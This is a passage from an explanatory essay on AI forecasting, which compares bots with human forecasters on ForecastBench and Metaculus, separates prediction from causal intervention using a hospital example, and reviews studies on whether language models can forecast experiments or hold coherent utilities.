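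There is another complication, which the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) examined in *The Copier Line*. On market questions, ForecastBench shows participants a recent market price, which is already a good forecast. The scores for August 2026 can therefore be compared with what someone would get by copying the price:

| Forecaster | Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
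| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters in 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

The baseline models lack the search tools of the leading systems, so the first row is weak evidence of how well those systems would do without the price. But the models would have scored better by repeating the price they were given than by revising it. Dominus tested 527 entries and found that 442 were significantly worse than the price. After a correction for the number of tests, none was demonstrably better. The superforecasters and Cassi AI's system came closest.

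### Forecasting the same questions at the same time

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a more direct comparison in its tournaments between AI systems, which it calls bots, and a team of ten Pro Forecasters. In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots answered 297 questions, and the Pros answered 99 of them. One question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of the year. Metaculus chose the ten best bots using only the questions the Pros didn't answer, then combined those bots' forecasts.

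The head-to-head score is based on the logarithmic rule. For a yes-or-no question, it is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the Pros' probability for it. If the event happens after the Pros gave it 0.60 and the bots 0.49, the bots score about −20. Their average score was −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the spring score runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so the data are compatible with a small advantage for either side. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the following season, again with no significant difference. However, four of the ten Pros individually beat every bot.

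AI systems have come close to the Pros sooner than expected. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that they would overtake the Pros by the middle of 2027. They have not clearly done so, but the two are already too close in accuracy to tell apart with about 100 questions.

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours on it, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the questions covered only about four months.

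The Cup also rewards persistence, because forecasters earn more points the longer their forecasts stay close to the truth, and a bot can revise every forecast daily without tiring. In the spring 2026 Cup, one of Metaculus's own simpler bots ranked 33rd against 1,130 people. *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* adds that it also ranked 33rd against only the 54 who had answered most of the questions, so much of its apparent success came from beating people who had taken little part.

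All these contests depend on keeping the answers from the machines. A language model may have read about a past event in training, and a search engine may return an article from after the supposed date of the forecast. The usual protection is to ask only about events that haven't happened yet. Metaculus also hides the Pros' forecasts from the bots, which could otherwise copy them. Developers testing on old questions can restrict their systems to a snapshot of earlier news, but one article with a wrong date can reveal the answer.

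*Tetlock Among the Machines*, a post on the blog Telling the Future, offers an explanation for the improvement. A person often relies on judgement because a full analysis would take a week. A language model can do the research in half an hour and look up a historical frequency for almost every part of the question. One system, for example, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. The post's author works with an AI forecasting company.

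Forecasters may also be approaching a limit. Goel, Reeves and colleagues found in 2010 that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3 per cent for sports results and 6 per cent for film revenues. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* replies that a small percentage gain can still reflect real skill. In the sports data, the market's gain over the simple model was half as large as the gain from considering the two teams' past results at all.

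### What better accuracy implies about who should decide

When a machine forecasts better than the people available, anyone who ignores it needs a reason. Meehl thought this was an ethical matter, because worse forecasts harm patients and prisoners. A doctor who has chosen a probability cut-off of 0.1 should compare it with the best available estimate, whether that comes from a machine or a colleague.

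Accuracy doesn't determine the cut-off, though, and the more accurate method can lead to worse decisions. In the hospital example, a rule that declares every patient healthy is correct for 94 per cent of patients, while the quick test is correct for only 71 per cent. Yet following the test led to a lower total loss, because a missed infection does much more harm than an unnecessary treatment. The same problem affects comparisons of machines with judges.

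The record also covers people and machines working separately, so it doesn't show how well a judge decides after seeing a score, because judges and doctors often override machine advice. The tournaments test forecasts of events over a few months, on questions someone else has already written. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists what they leave untested, including forecasts over decades and forecasts of what a policy would change. People making decisions need the second kind most. Even a bail judge has to predict what a defendant would do if released, which is why the missing outcomes were such a problem.

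## From predicting outcomes to predicting the results of actions

Suppose a hospital has records of 200 patients with the same disease, half severely ill and half mildly ill. Doctors gave a drug to most of the severely ill patients but to few of the mildly ill ones.

| | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
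| Mild | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All | 100 | 33 (33%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |

Within each group, treated patients died less often than untreated ones. But across all 200 patients, the treated died more often, because most of them were severely ill to begin with. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Severity is a confounder, meaning that it influences both who gets the treatment and who dies.

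A predictor that knew only whether a patient had received the drug would forecast a 0.33 chance of death for treated patients and 0.20 for untreated patients. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and no other pair of forecasts would get a better Brier score. But a doctor who read them as advice would stop using a drug that saves lives.

### Observing a treatment and giving it

The forecasts of 0.33 and 0.20 describe patients whom doctors had already chosen to treat or not to treat. A doctor who is still deciding needs to know what would happen if they set the treatment themselves. In the notation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl made popular, P(death | treated) is the probability of death among patients who happened to get the drug, and P(death | do(treat)) is the probability of death if someone intervenes to give it. For these patients, assuming that severity is the only confounder,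 the two are:

P(death | treated) = 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.33

P(death | do(treat)) = 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.225

Both lines use the same death rates, 40 per cent for severe patients and 5 per cent for mild ones. The weights differ because 80 per cent of the treated patients were severely ill, compared with 50 per cent of all patients. The same calculation for withholding the drug gives a probability of death of 0.20 from observation and 0.35 from intervention. Among 200 such patients, 45 would therefore die if everyone were treated and 70 if no one were. Causal decision theory calculates expected utility from the intervention probabilities, but its rival, evidential decision theory, does not.

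Giving the predictor more information about the patients doesn't necessarily help. If its only input were severity, it would forecast 0.44 for severe patients and 0.09 for mild ones. The 0.44 averages the 40 per cent death rate of the 80 treated patients with the 60 per cent rate of the 20 untreated ones, so it is right only while doctors keep treating four severe patients in five. If they treated none, the true figure would be 0.60.

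### Pneumonia patients with asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s research project that ran into this problem with real patients. The project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One of the systems produced readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

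The rule matched the data because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, which was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without that care, they would have been at much higher risk. A hospital that used the forecasts to decide whom to send home could have denied asthma patients the care that made their predicted risk low.

Although neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, the researchers decided not to use them on patients. They knew how to correct a network for asthma, but they worried that it might have learned similar patterns they could not see, such as a low predicted risk for pregnant women who, like the asthma patients, had received aggressive care. They chose logistic regression, a simpler method in which they could find the weight on asthma and change it by hand.

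Caruana and colleagues later fitted a newer kind of readable model to records of 14,199 patients from the same project. The model again gave a lower risk to patients with asthma, and also to those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. Being able to read a model helps an expert spot such a pattern and change the asthma weight from negative to positive. But if nearly all the patients with asthma got intensive care, the data can't show how large the weight should be.

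A forecast that is dangerous for one decision can still be right for another. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, a 2022 talk, Caruana said that the unrepaired model was a good one for health insurers. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die given the care they actually get, and its calculations don't change that care.

### Umbrellas and rain dances

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, use two choices about rain to explain when a plain forecast is enough. Someone who sees clouds has to decide whether to carry an umbrella, and needs only the chance of rain. Someone facing a drought has to decide whether to pay for a rain dance, and needs to know whether rain dances cause rain. The paper expresses the difference in a formula, where X is the choice, Y is the outcome (rain) and π is the payoff, which depends on both:

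dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y × ∂Y/∂X)

The term ∂π/∂X is the direct payoff of the choice at a given level of rain, so calculating it requires a forecast of rain. The term in brackets is the effect of rain on the payoff multiplied by the effect of the choice on rain, so calculating it requires a causal estimate. For an umbrella, the term in brackets is zero because an umbrella doesn't affect the rain. For a rain dance, ∂π/∂X is zero because the dance has value only through the rain it might bring.

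The paper's main example of an umbrella problem is hip and knee replacement among older Americans. The operation is painful and recovery takes months, so it is futile for someone who dies soon afterwards. Of the patients who had the operation in 2010, 4.2 per cent died between one and twelve months later. Among the tenth with the highest predicted risk, 24 per cent died in that period. Kleinberg and colleagues estimate that giving this group's operations to other eligible patients would avoid about 10,500 futile operations a year.

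Even this example depends on causal knowledge. The researchers took the benefits of the surgery as established. They left out deaths in the first month, since the operation might have caused them. They also considered whether the riskiest patients might gain the most from a new joint. They could check this only indirectly, through earlier visits and injections for joint pain. The umbrella is an easy case partly because everybody knows that umbrellas keep off rain. A forecast is enough only when the action doesn't change the thing forecast and people already know how well the action works. The infection example met both conditions, but only because the doctor's table assumed that treatment always succeeds.

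Several of the paper's other examples don't meet these conditions. It suggests predicting how long workers will be unemployed, to help them decide how much to save and how to look for work. Saving doesn't shorten unemployment, so that decision is like taking an umbrella. But workers choose a way of looking for jobs because it may shorten their unemployment. The paper also mentions lenders who estimate whether a borrower will repay, although a high interest rate can itself make repayment less likely. Bail is closer to the umbrella example, because jail almost always prevents a defendant from missing a court date, but jail may also cause the defendant to lose a job and so affect what they do later.

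The difference between the two kinds of prediction is greatest when officials use a forecast to decide who gets help. Suppose a programme has one place left. One teenager has a 0.50 chance of being involved in a shooting, which the programme would lower to 0.48. Another has a 0.20 chance, which it would lower to 0.10. Ranking by risk gives the place to the first teenager, but the programme would reduce the second teenager's risk by five times as much. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* describes real systems that rank people by risk, including one that prioritised American police officers for training and one that identified newborns in New Zealand for preventive services. Ranking by risk may be sensible if the help works about equally well for everyone, but officials can't tell from the risk scores whether it does.

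Few real decisions are purely of the umbrella kind, then, though many come close enough for a better forecast to be valuable.

### Trials and assumptions

A randomised trial is the most reliable way to get a causal answer. If the hospital had tossed a coin for each of the 200 patients, about 50 severe and 50 mild patients would have received the drug. On average, 22.5 of those 100 would have died, compared with 35 of the other 100. In trial data, the observed probability and the probability under intervention are the same apart from chance. A developer could train a predictor on these data with an ordinary proper scoring rule, and it would forecast the effects of treatment. A more powerful learning method wouldn't fix the problem with the hospital's records, because the problem comes from how doctors chose whom to treat.

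But trials are expensive, and Caruana and colleagues point out that randomising patients' care is usually unethical. Trials also need many participants. With 100 patients in each arm, the estimated effect of 12.5 percentage points has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the trial could barely distinguish the drug from one that does nothing.

Predictions can support a trial by reducing this margin. *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (2025) and *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) both use a language model to predict participants' outcomes, including from written records that ordinary statistical methods can't handle. Accounting for the predicted differences leaves less random variation in the comparison. If the methods work as intended, bad predictions don't bias the result,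 because the coin toss still determines who gets the treatment.

When nobody can run a trial, an analyst has to rely on assumptions about what causes what. The calculation of 0.225 and 0.35 assumed that, among patients of equal severity, nothing else affected both the doctors' choice and the risk of death. The analyst can't check this from the table. Perhaps the 20 untreated severe patients were so frail that doctors thought the drug too risky, and 60 per cent of them would have died with or without it. The other 80 might then have had the same death rate, 40 per cent, without the drug. The analyst must also use severity as doctors recorded it before treatment, because severity afterwards depends partly on what the drug did.

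Chance can sometimes partly replace a randomized trial, as it did in the New York bail study. But someone still had to know how the courts assigned cases and argue that the comparison between judges was fair.

### Agents that run their own tests

A machine that can act may be able to answer causal questions by trying things out. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated systems, such as greenhouses and hospital wards, whose output had dropped. A language model agent received a list of about 25 controls and had 15 experiments to find a repair. In each experiment, it could either record 400 units as they were running or set the controls itself and record the results for 400 new units.

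The simulations contained causal traps. In some, the records pointed to moving a control in the wrong direction, as the hospital's totals point to withholding the drug. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, repaired 56 per cent of these. To pass the whole test, a model had to recommend a repair that achieved at least 90 per cent of the possible improvement and explain the cause correctly. Astra passed in 43 per cent of cases and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 17 per cent. No model repaired more than 6 per cent of the systems with two independent causes, or of those where a treatment helped one subgroup and harmed another.

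Agents that had tried a working repair recommended it 95 per cent of the time, but many never tried one. When only the repair was scored, and not the explanation, Astra succeeded in 53 per cent of cases. A simple script that ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tested them succeeded in 51 per cent, so correlations can be useful for choosing what to test even when they are a poor basis for deciding what to do.

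Chen and colleagues assigned the causal roles of the controls at random, so knowledge of real greenhouses did not help. An engineer with a good theory of the system would have fewer controls to test, and a language model might too. The results also come from simulations, where a failed experiment harms nobody. In a hospital, an agent that learned by acting would make treatment decisions while it learned, so it would be decision support only if a person approved each trial.

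### Language models that forecast experiments

A language model may be able to forecast the effect of an action without taking it, because its training text includes reports of experiments. Researchers have tested this mostly on social science experiments.

For *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 American survey experiments with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to answer as a range of Americans would after seeing each version of the survey material, and used the difference between the answers as the predicted effect. The model's predictions were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. In an earlier version of the paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt and colleagues, the correlation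 between the model's predictions and the real effects was 0.85. The correlation remained high for studies that weren't public when the model's training data ended, which is evidence that the model hadn't simply memorised the results.

However, the model systematically overestimated the effects, and a correlation doesn't reveal this. If three messages would raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 points, forecasts of 2, 4 and 6 correlate perfectly with the true effects. The forecasts are good enough for choosing the best message, but a campaign that needed a gain of 5 points to justify its cost would wrongly go ahead, expecting 6 points and getting 3.

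Other tests have found similar limits. *The AI interviewer* reports that *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) achieved about 78 per cent accuracy on 276 field experiments, which study people in ordinary settings. It also describes an attempt to replicate 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. The model reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Interactions matter when deciding whom a treatment would help.

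A model can also be good at predicting what people will say but bad at predicting how an intervention will change it. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) used an experiment that tested 11 ways of encouraging concern about the climate on 59,508 people in 62 countries. Three small language models predicted individual answers almost as well as standard regressions fitted to people's answers, with average errors of 24 to 26 percentage points compared with 23 to 24. But the language models' error in predicting the effects of the interventions was about 9 points, compared with about 4 for the regressions. Showing the language models examples of similar people's answers improved their predictions of individual answers but made their estimates of effects worse in eight of nine comparisons.

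The models' simulated answers also linked people's beliefs and actions too closely. The correlation between the two was 0.11 among the real participants and 0.39 in one model's simulated answers. All three models were old and cheap by 2026, so the sizes of these errors are weak evidence about the best current systems, but the warning about testing still applies to newer models. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. This improved the models' predictions of answers in new studies, but Li and Ji's evidence suggests that such training does not necessarily improve predictions of effects.

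*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) reports the best results so far. Vivalt gave models the plans that researchers had registered before their experiments and asked them to predict the size of each effect without internet access. She tested each model only on studies whose results became public after its training data ended, which left 862 questions from 21 papers for GPT-6 Astra. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a forecast that every effect would equal the average in the other papers. On a test whose scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, those errors would be 0.8 and 1.2 points. The models' 80 per cent ranges contained the true result about 80 per cent of the time and were wider for effects that were harder to predict.

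Vivalt didn't ask people to forecast the same effects, so her study can't show that models forecast them better than experts do. It covers 21 papers for the newest model, and most of the questions she drew from the plans had no clear match in the published results. Still, an official with no trial to consult might reasonably prefer a model's forecast to a guess.

Results in natural science have been harder to predict. For *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) wrote 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Models from late 2025 and earlier answered 14 to 26 per cent correctly, and human experts about 20 per cent. The experts were much better than the models at recognising which results they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5 per cent on experiments they considered unpredictable to about 80 per cent on those they considered most predictable,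 while the models' accuracy stayed near 20 per cent regardless of how predictable they considered the experiment. A laboratory could therefore skip some experiments by relying on an expert's predictions, but not by relying on a model's. Newer models may have closed this gap, since Vivalt found that the models she tested gave useful information about their own uncertainty, though on a different subject.

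Forecasts are least reliable for actions unlike any that people have tried. *Snake Oil or Panacea?* (Schlegelmilch and Dome, 2026) found that models which predict behaviour from descriptions of an experiment could be badly wrong under new conditions, and sometimes predicted the reverse of the true relationship. The usual checks didn't reveal this because they tested the models on conditions similar to those in the training data.

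### Who puts an option on the list

In nearly all of these tests, people had chosen the actions. Researchers had designed the interventions that Vivalt's models assessed, and the agents in *ACED* started with a list of controls. The hospital's comparison of treating everyone with treating no one also omits the option of treating only the severe patients. That would lead to 50 deaths among the 200, 5 more than treating everyone, but would use half as much of the drug. The table already contained the data needed to work this out, but someone had to think of the option.

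Systems such as Co-Scientist already propose ideas, so a person need not do it. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained a small model to predict which of two research ideas will do better. A hospital could connect similar systems, one to propose treatments and another to forecast their effects. The doctor would still have to reject any treatment that the hospital couldn't provide or that the patient would refuse. But if the doctor saw only the three proposals with the best forecasts, the software would already have ruled out the others.

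## Where values enter a prediction and a choice

A doctor who has a list of treatments and a forecast for each still has to decide which risks are worth taking. In the simplest division of labour, the machine supplies the probabilities, and the doctor and patient supply the values. The infection example shows how the two fit together. Let p be the probability of infection, C the loss from treatment and H the harm that treatment would prevent. Treating loses C for certain and waiting loses p × H on average, so treating is better when

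p > C / H

With losses of 10 and 100, the cut-off is 0.10, so a patient with a forecast of 0.15 should have the treatment. Suppose a second patient has the same forecast but drives a lorry for a living, and the drowsiness the drug causes raises the loss from treatment to 20. That patient's cut-off is 0.20, so waiting is better. The doctor can use the same forecast for both patients, and the developer of the predictor doesn't need to know their jobs.

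Anyone who knows a cut-off can also work out the values it implies. Treating a healthy patient wastes 10, while leaving an infected one untreated loses 90 more than treating would have. A cut-off of 0.10 therefore implies that a missed infection is nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. By default, much classification software reports "positive" when a probability passes 0.5, which suits only people who consider the two mistakes equally bad.

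H is the harm that treatment prevents, which may be less than the harm of the infection. If the drug worked for only 60 per cent of infected patients, H would be 60 and the first patient's cut-off would rise to 0.17, so that patient should wait too. Setting a cut-off therefore requires a forecast of the treatment's effect as well as values.

### What it is worth to work out the payoffs

Someone has to find C and H, a task that Agrawal and colleagues call judgement. Suppose the bank in their card-fraud example has to decide on a payment of 100 dollars that has a 0.10 chance of being fraudulent. If refusing an honest customer costs the bank only a 2-dollar fee, it should refuse any payment with a fraud probability above 2/102, or about 0.02, including this one. If some offended customers close their accounts, the average cost of a wrong refusal may be 25 dollars. The cut-off is then 25/125,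 or 0.20, and the bank should approve the payment.

They model how the value of a forecast depends on how hard this work is. A person chooses between a safe option, which always pays the same, and a risky one, whose payoff depends on the state of the world. Prediction reveals the state, and judgement reveals what the risky option would pay in one state. Judgement takes time, and a delayed payoff is worth less.

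For example, suppose the safe option pays 12. There are two equally likely states, and in each the risky option is equally likely to pay 20 or 0. Someone who knows nothing more chooses the safe option, because the risky one pays 10 on average. A perfect forecast alone doesn't help, because the person learns the state but not what the risky option would pay in it. Someone with both a forecast and judgement has to work out the risky option's payoff only in the state that holds, and takes that option if it pays 20. The average payoff is then 16, minus the loss from the delay.

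| Share of value left after judging one state | Best average payoff without a forecast | Best average payoff with a forecast | Gain from the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 12.0 | 12.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.94 | 12.7 | 15.0 | 2.3 |
| 1.00 | 14.0 | 16.0 | 2.0 |

When judgement is very slow, nobody attempts it, so the forecast is worthless. As judgement gets easier, the forecast becomes more valuable, so the two are complements. But when judgement is almost effortless, a person can work out the payoffs in both states beforehand and do fairly well without a forecast. Making judgement easier still then reduces the value of the forecast, so the two become substitutes. Agrawal and colleagues summarise their result as prediction and judgement being complements as long as judgement is not too difficult, but their proof shows that judgement must not be too easy either.

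They also speculate about which decisions people would keep. Common situations come up so often that someone learns the best action for each and programs it into a machine. The rarest situations are so hard to predict that a machine can apply a default. People would judge the cases in between, where a forecast is available but nobody has yet worked out what to do.

*Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) shows that better forecasts make some kinds of judgement more valuable and others less. For example, a bank might refuse loans to new firms because it can't tell which will repay. A loan officer can change that decision only by noticing a hidden advantage, such as a large order that is about to arrive. Once the bank has accurate forecasts, it lends to the firms that are likely to repay, and the officer's ability to spot hidden drawbacks becomes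 more valuable.

The same paper explains why a person might sensibly leave some decisions to a machine even when they could improve on its choices. If watching more cases makes someone worse at judging each one, they should concentrate on the cases where judgement matters most and follow the forecast in the rest. They keep formal authority over the remaining cases, but the machine has what the paper calls "real authority".

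### Machines that predict what people prefer

Agrawal and colleagues leave judgement to people because they assume it is "not a prediction problem", but they are more cautious in the conclusion of *Exploring the Impact*. Each time a person overrules a machine, the machine gains an example it can use to learn to predict that person's judgement. The paper lists three obstacles to this: some situations are too rare to provide enough examples, some people will refuse to share private information, and workers have a reason to sabotage the training of a machine that might replace them.

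Developers of language models already train machines to predict human judgements. During post-training, they often use a reward model, a separate model that learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. The usual formula, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, gives each response a score u:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_A − u_B))

If A's score is higher than B's by 1, the reward model predicts that a rater will prefer A 73 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the scores to fit raters' choices. Savage showed that an observer could recover a consistent person's utilities from their choices, and a reward model does something similar for a group of raters. So the assumption that judgement is not a prediction problem is too strong, at least where people have already made many similar choices.

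But a good prediction of what people usually prefer can be wrong for a particular person. Suppose that 60 of 100 patients put the loss from treatment at 10 and the other 40 put it at 20. A system that used the average, 14, would have a cut-off of 0.14 and would treat all 100 patients at a forecast of 0.15. Each of the 40 would lose 20 from treatment, compared with an average loss of 15 from waiting.

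A system could instead ask each patient to describe what matters to them and turn the description into numbers. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested this approach with six language models, using examples about flights, apartments and hotels. If a model estimates that one flight is worth 300 dollars to a traveller and another is worth 240, it should also estimate that 60 dollars would make up for taking the worse flight at the same price. The models' estimates were persistently inconsistent, particularly across different ways of asking. A doctor who relied on such a system could get a different C for the same patient by changing the question. No question can reveal a preference that the patient has not yet constructed.

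### Measuring the utilities of language models

If a language model recommends a treatment without being told how bad the side effects and the infection are, its recommendation still implies some weighting of the two. That weighting comes from its training. Researchers have therefore tried to measure what language models prefer and whether those preferences are stable.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, claim that language models have coherent utilities. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to answer A or B, and the researchers asked each question with the outcomes in both orders. They then fitted a utility to every outcome, using the formula

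P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is how much its utility varies from one answer to the next, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If the fitted utilities also predict choices the researchers left out of the fitting, a single ranking describes the model's choices well.

The fit was better for larger models. The largest preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples, whereas random answers would produce such circles in 25 per cent. These models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the expected utility of its possible results. When they answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues also found disturbing utilities, such as those fitted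 to GPT-4o's choices, from which they calculated that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Some of this structure may come from requiring the model to answer A or B. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, report that the high-level findings did not replicate when a model could also answer that it was indifferent. They also gave five models an international opinion survey and changed only how they presented the answer options. This often moved the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

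Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that a utility function fitted to a fixed list of choices is weak evidence of coherent values, and that the values should also extend to new cases. They took 100 statements from the earlier study and used a language model to write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, making a ladder of seven steps. They then had models choose between each step and 30 other statements. A model's choices are inconsistent if, for example, it chooses the fourth step over some statement 50 per cent of the time but the more attractive fifth step only 48 per cent of the time. Across 16 versions of models, an average of only 59.5 per cent of the comparisons between a whole ladder and a statement had no such reversal. The best result was 80.1 per cent. Yet the models picked the better of two steps from the same ladder 97 per cent of the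 time, so they could recognise the correct order.

This test is strict, because one small dip among seven steps counts as a failure. The models' choices mostly moved in the right direction. Ajayi and colleagues found no clear improvement with model size. Reasoning before answering helped all three GPT-5.4 models, raising the smallest from 25 to 58 per cent, but it made GLM-4.5 less consistent. Results also depend on the subject. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models rarely chose in circles when the choices were economic, but notes that this coherence is different from ignoring economically irrelevant features of a question.

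The contradictions may arise because a model's answers come from several consistent rankings instead of one. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this on seven models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. One task used the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, and the executive before an old woman, but the old woman before the athlete. A mixture of rankings often predicted such choices better than one ranking with random errors, although one ranking was enough for some models. The models also gave contradictory answers when comparing city populations, a task with correct answers, so conflicting values can't be the whole explanation.

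The surrounding task also affects a model's choices. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between outcomes both with no context and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed between contexts (the average correlation was 0.96), but 60.8 per cent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two of them. For the median pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another. If the ratio of C to H changed by that much, a cut-off of 0.10 could become 0.25, and the patient with a forecast of 0.15 would no longer get the treatment.

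These changes may mean that the model's own preferences changed, or that a model writing a Reddit post was predicting what a Reddit user would choose. Trhlik and colleagues did not separate the two explanations. Either would be a problem for a doctor who wanted consistent advice. Longer answers may not make the advice more consistent. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) found only a weak correlation between the values that models expressed in short and long responses.

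Even a stable ranking may have little effect on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven models' choices and correctly predicted 94 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting. They then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and grant proposals, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. Other language models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake. Work done for an outcome the writer ranked highly won 51.2 per cent of comparisons with work done for one it ranked low, which is no better than chance. The judges could detect better work, because work done with an instruction to make an effort won 76.8 per cent of comparisons with work done from the same prompt without it.

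Language models' choices are therefore structured enough for a utility function to summarise them, but the exact utilities depend on how someone asks, which makes them a poor source for C and H. Even perfectly stable utilities would be a poor source, because the lorry driver has no reason to accept a model's rating of how bad drowsiness is. A hospital that wants a language model to recommend treatments should give it the patient's own losses, then check that the recommendation follows from them.

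### Rudner, Jeffrey and the value-free forecast

The forecast itself may be free of values if people supply all the losses. Philosophers of science argued about a similar question in the 1950s. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner pointed out that scientists accept and reject hypotheses even though evidence never makes a hypothesis certain. They must therefore decide when the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, Rudner thought people should demand much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

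Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses. They can report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. He added that no single standard of evidence would suit all the decisions that one hypothesis can affect, because a mistake may be far more serious in some than in others. For example, a laboratory that reported "infected" whenever the probability passed 0.10 would help the first patient but mislead the second, the lorry driver, whereas both can use a reported probability of 0.15.

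Rudner had anticipated this reply in his 1953 paper. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.15 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.15, and so must have decided that the evidence for that figure was good enough.

This argument isn't convincing when applied to one person's credences. Someone who thinks the infection rate among such patients is equally likely to be 0.10 or 0.20 has a credence of 0.15 that such a patient is infected. They can compare that credence with a cut-off without accepting either rate, or any other claim about the true probability.

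Rudner's argument is stronger for a published forecast. A developer has to stop collecting data at some point and release a predictor, and doing so can be a mistake. In the hospital's records, 90 of the 600 flagged patients had the infection, so the forecast of 0.15 has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. That is precise enough for a doctor with a cut-off of 0.10. If the hospital had records of only 60 flagged patients, 9 of them infected, the margin would be about 9 points, and the true rate could easily be below the first patient's cut-off or above the lorry driver's. Whether to release that forecast or wait for more records depends on how much harm a bad forecast would do and how much harm patients would suffer during the wait.

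### Choices inside the predictor

Developers also make choices that affect the number itself, including choices about the data. The hospital records patients only as "infected" or "not infected", but some laboratory results are borderline. Suppose the laboratory had recorded 30 borderline cases among the flagged patients as not infected. If it had recorded them as infected, the forecast for a flagged patient would have been 120/600, or 0.20. The laboratory had to accept or reject a hypothesis about each of these patients, as Rudner described, and the predictor then learned from those decisions. A doctor who sees only the forecast can't tell which standard the laboratory used.

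The penalty that a developer uses in training can also contain values. A proper scoring rule gives a probability, but a developer who worries about missed infections might make errors on infected patients count nine times as much. For a group with an infection rate of p, the output with the lowest average penalty is then

9p / (9p + 1 − p)

For flagged patients, the output is 0.61 instead of 0.15. If the software recommends treatment whenever its output is above 0.5, it makes the same choices as a doctor with a cut-off of 0.10. But the output now includes the first patient's values. For the lorry driver, a missed infection is only four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, because his losses are 80 and 20. With a weight of four, the output would have been 0.41, and the software would not have recommended treatment. If the developer published the weight, a doctor could convert 0.61 back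 to 0.15. Without it, the doctor might mistake 0.61 for the probability of infection.

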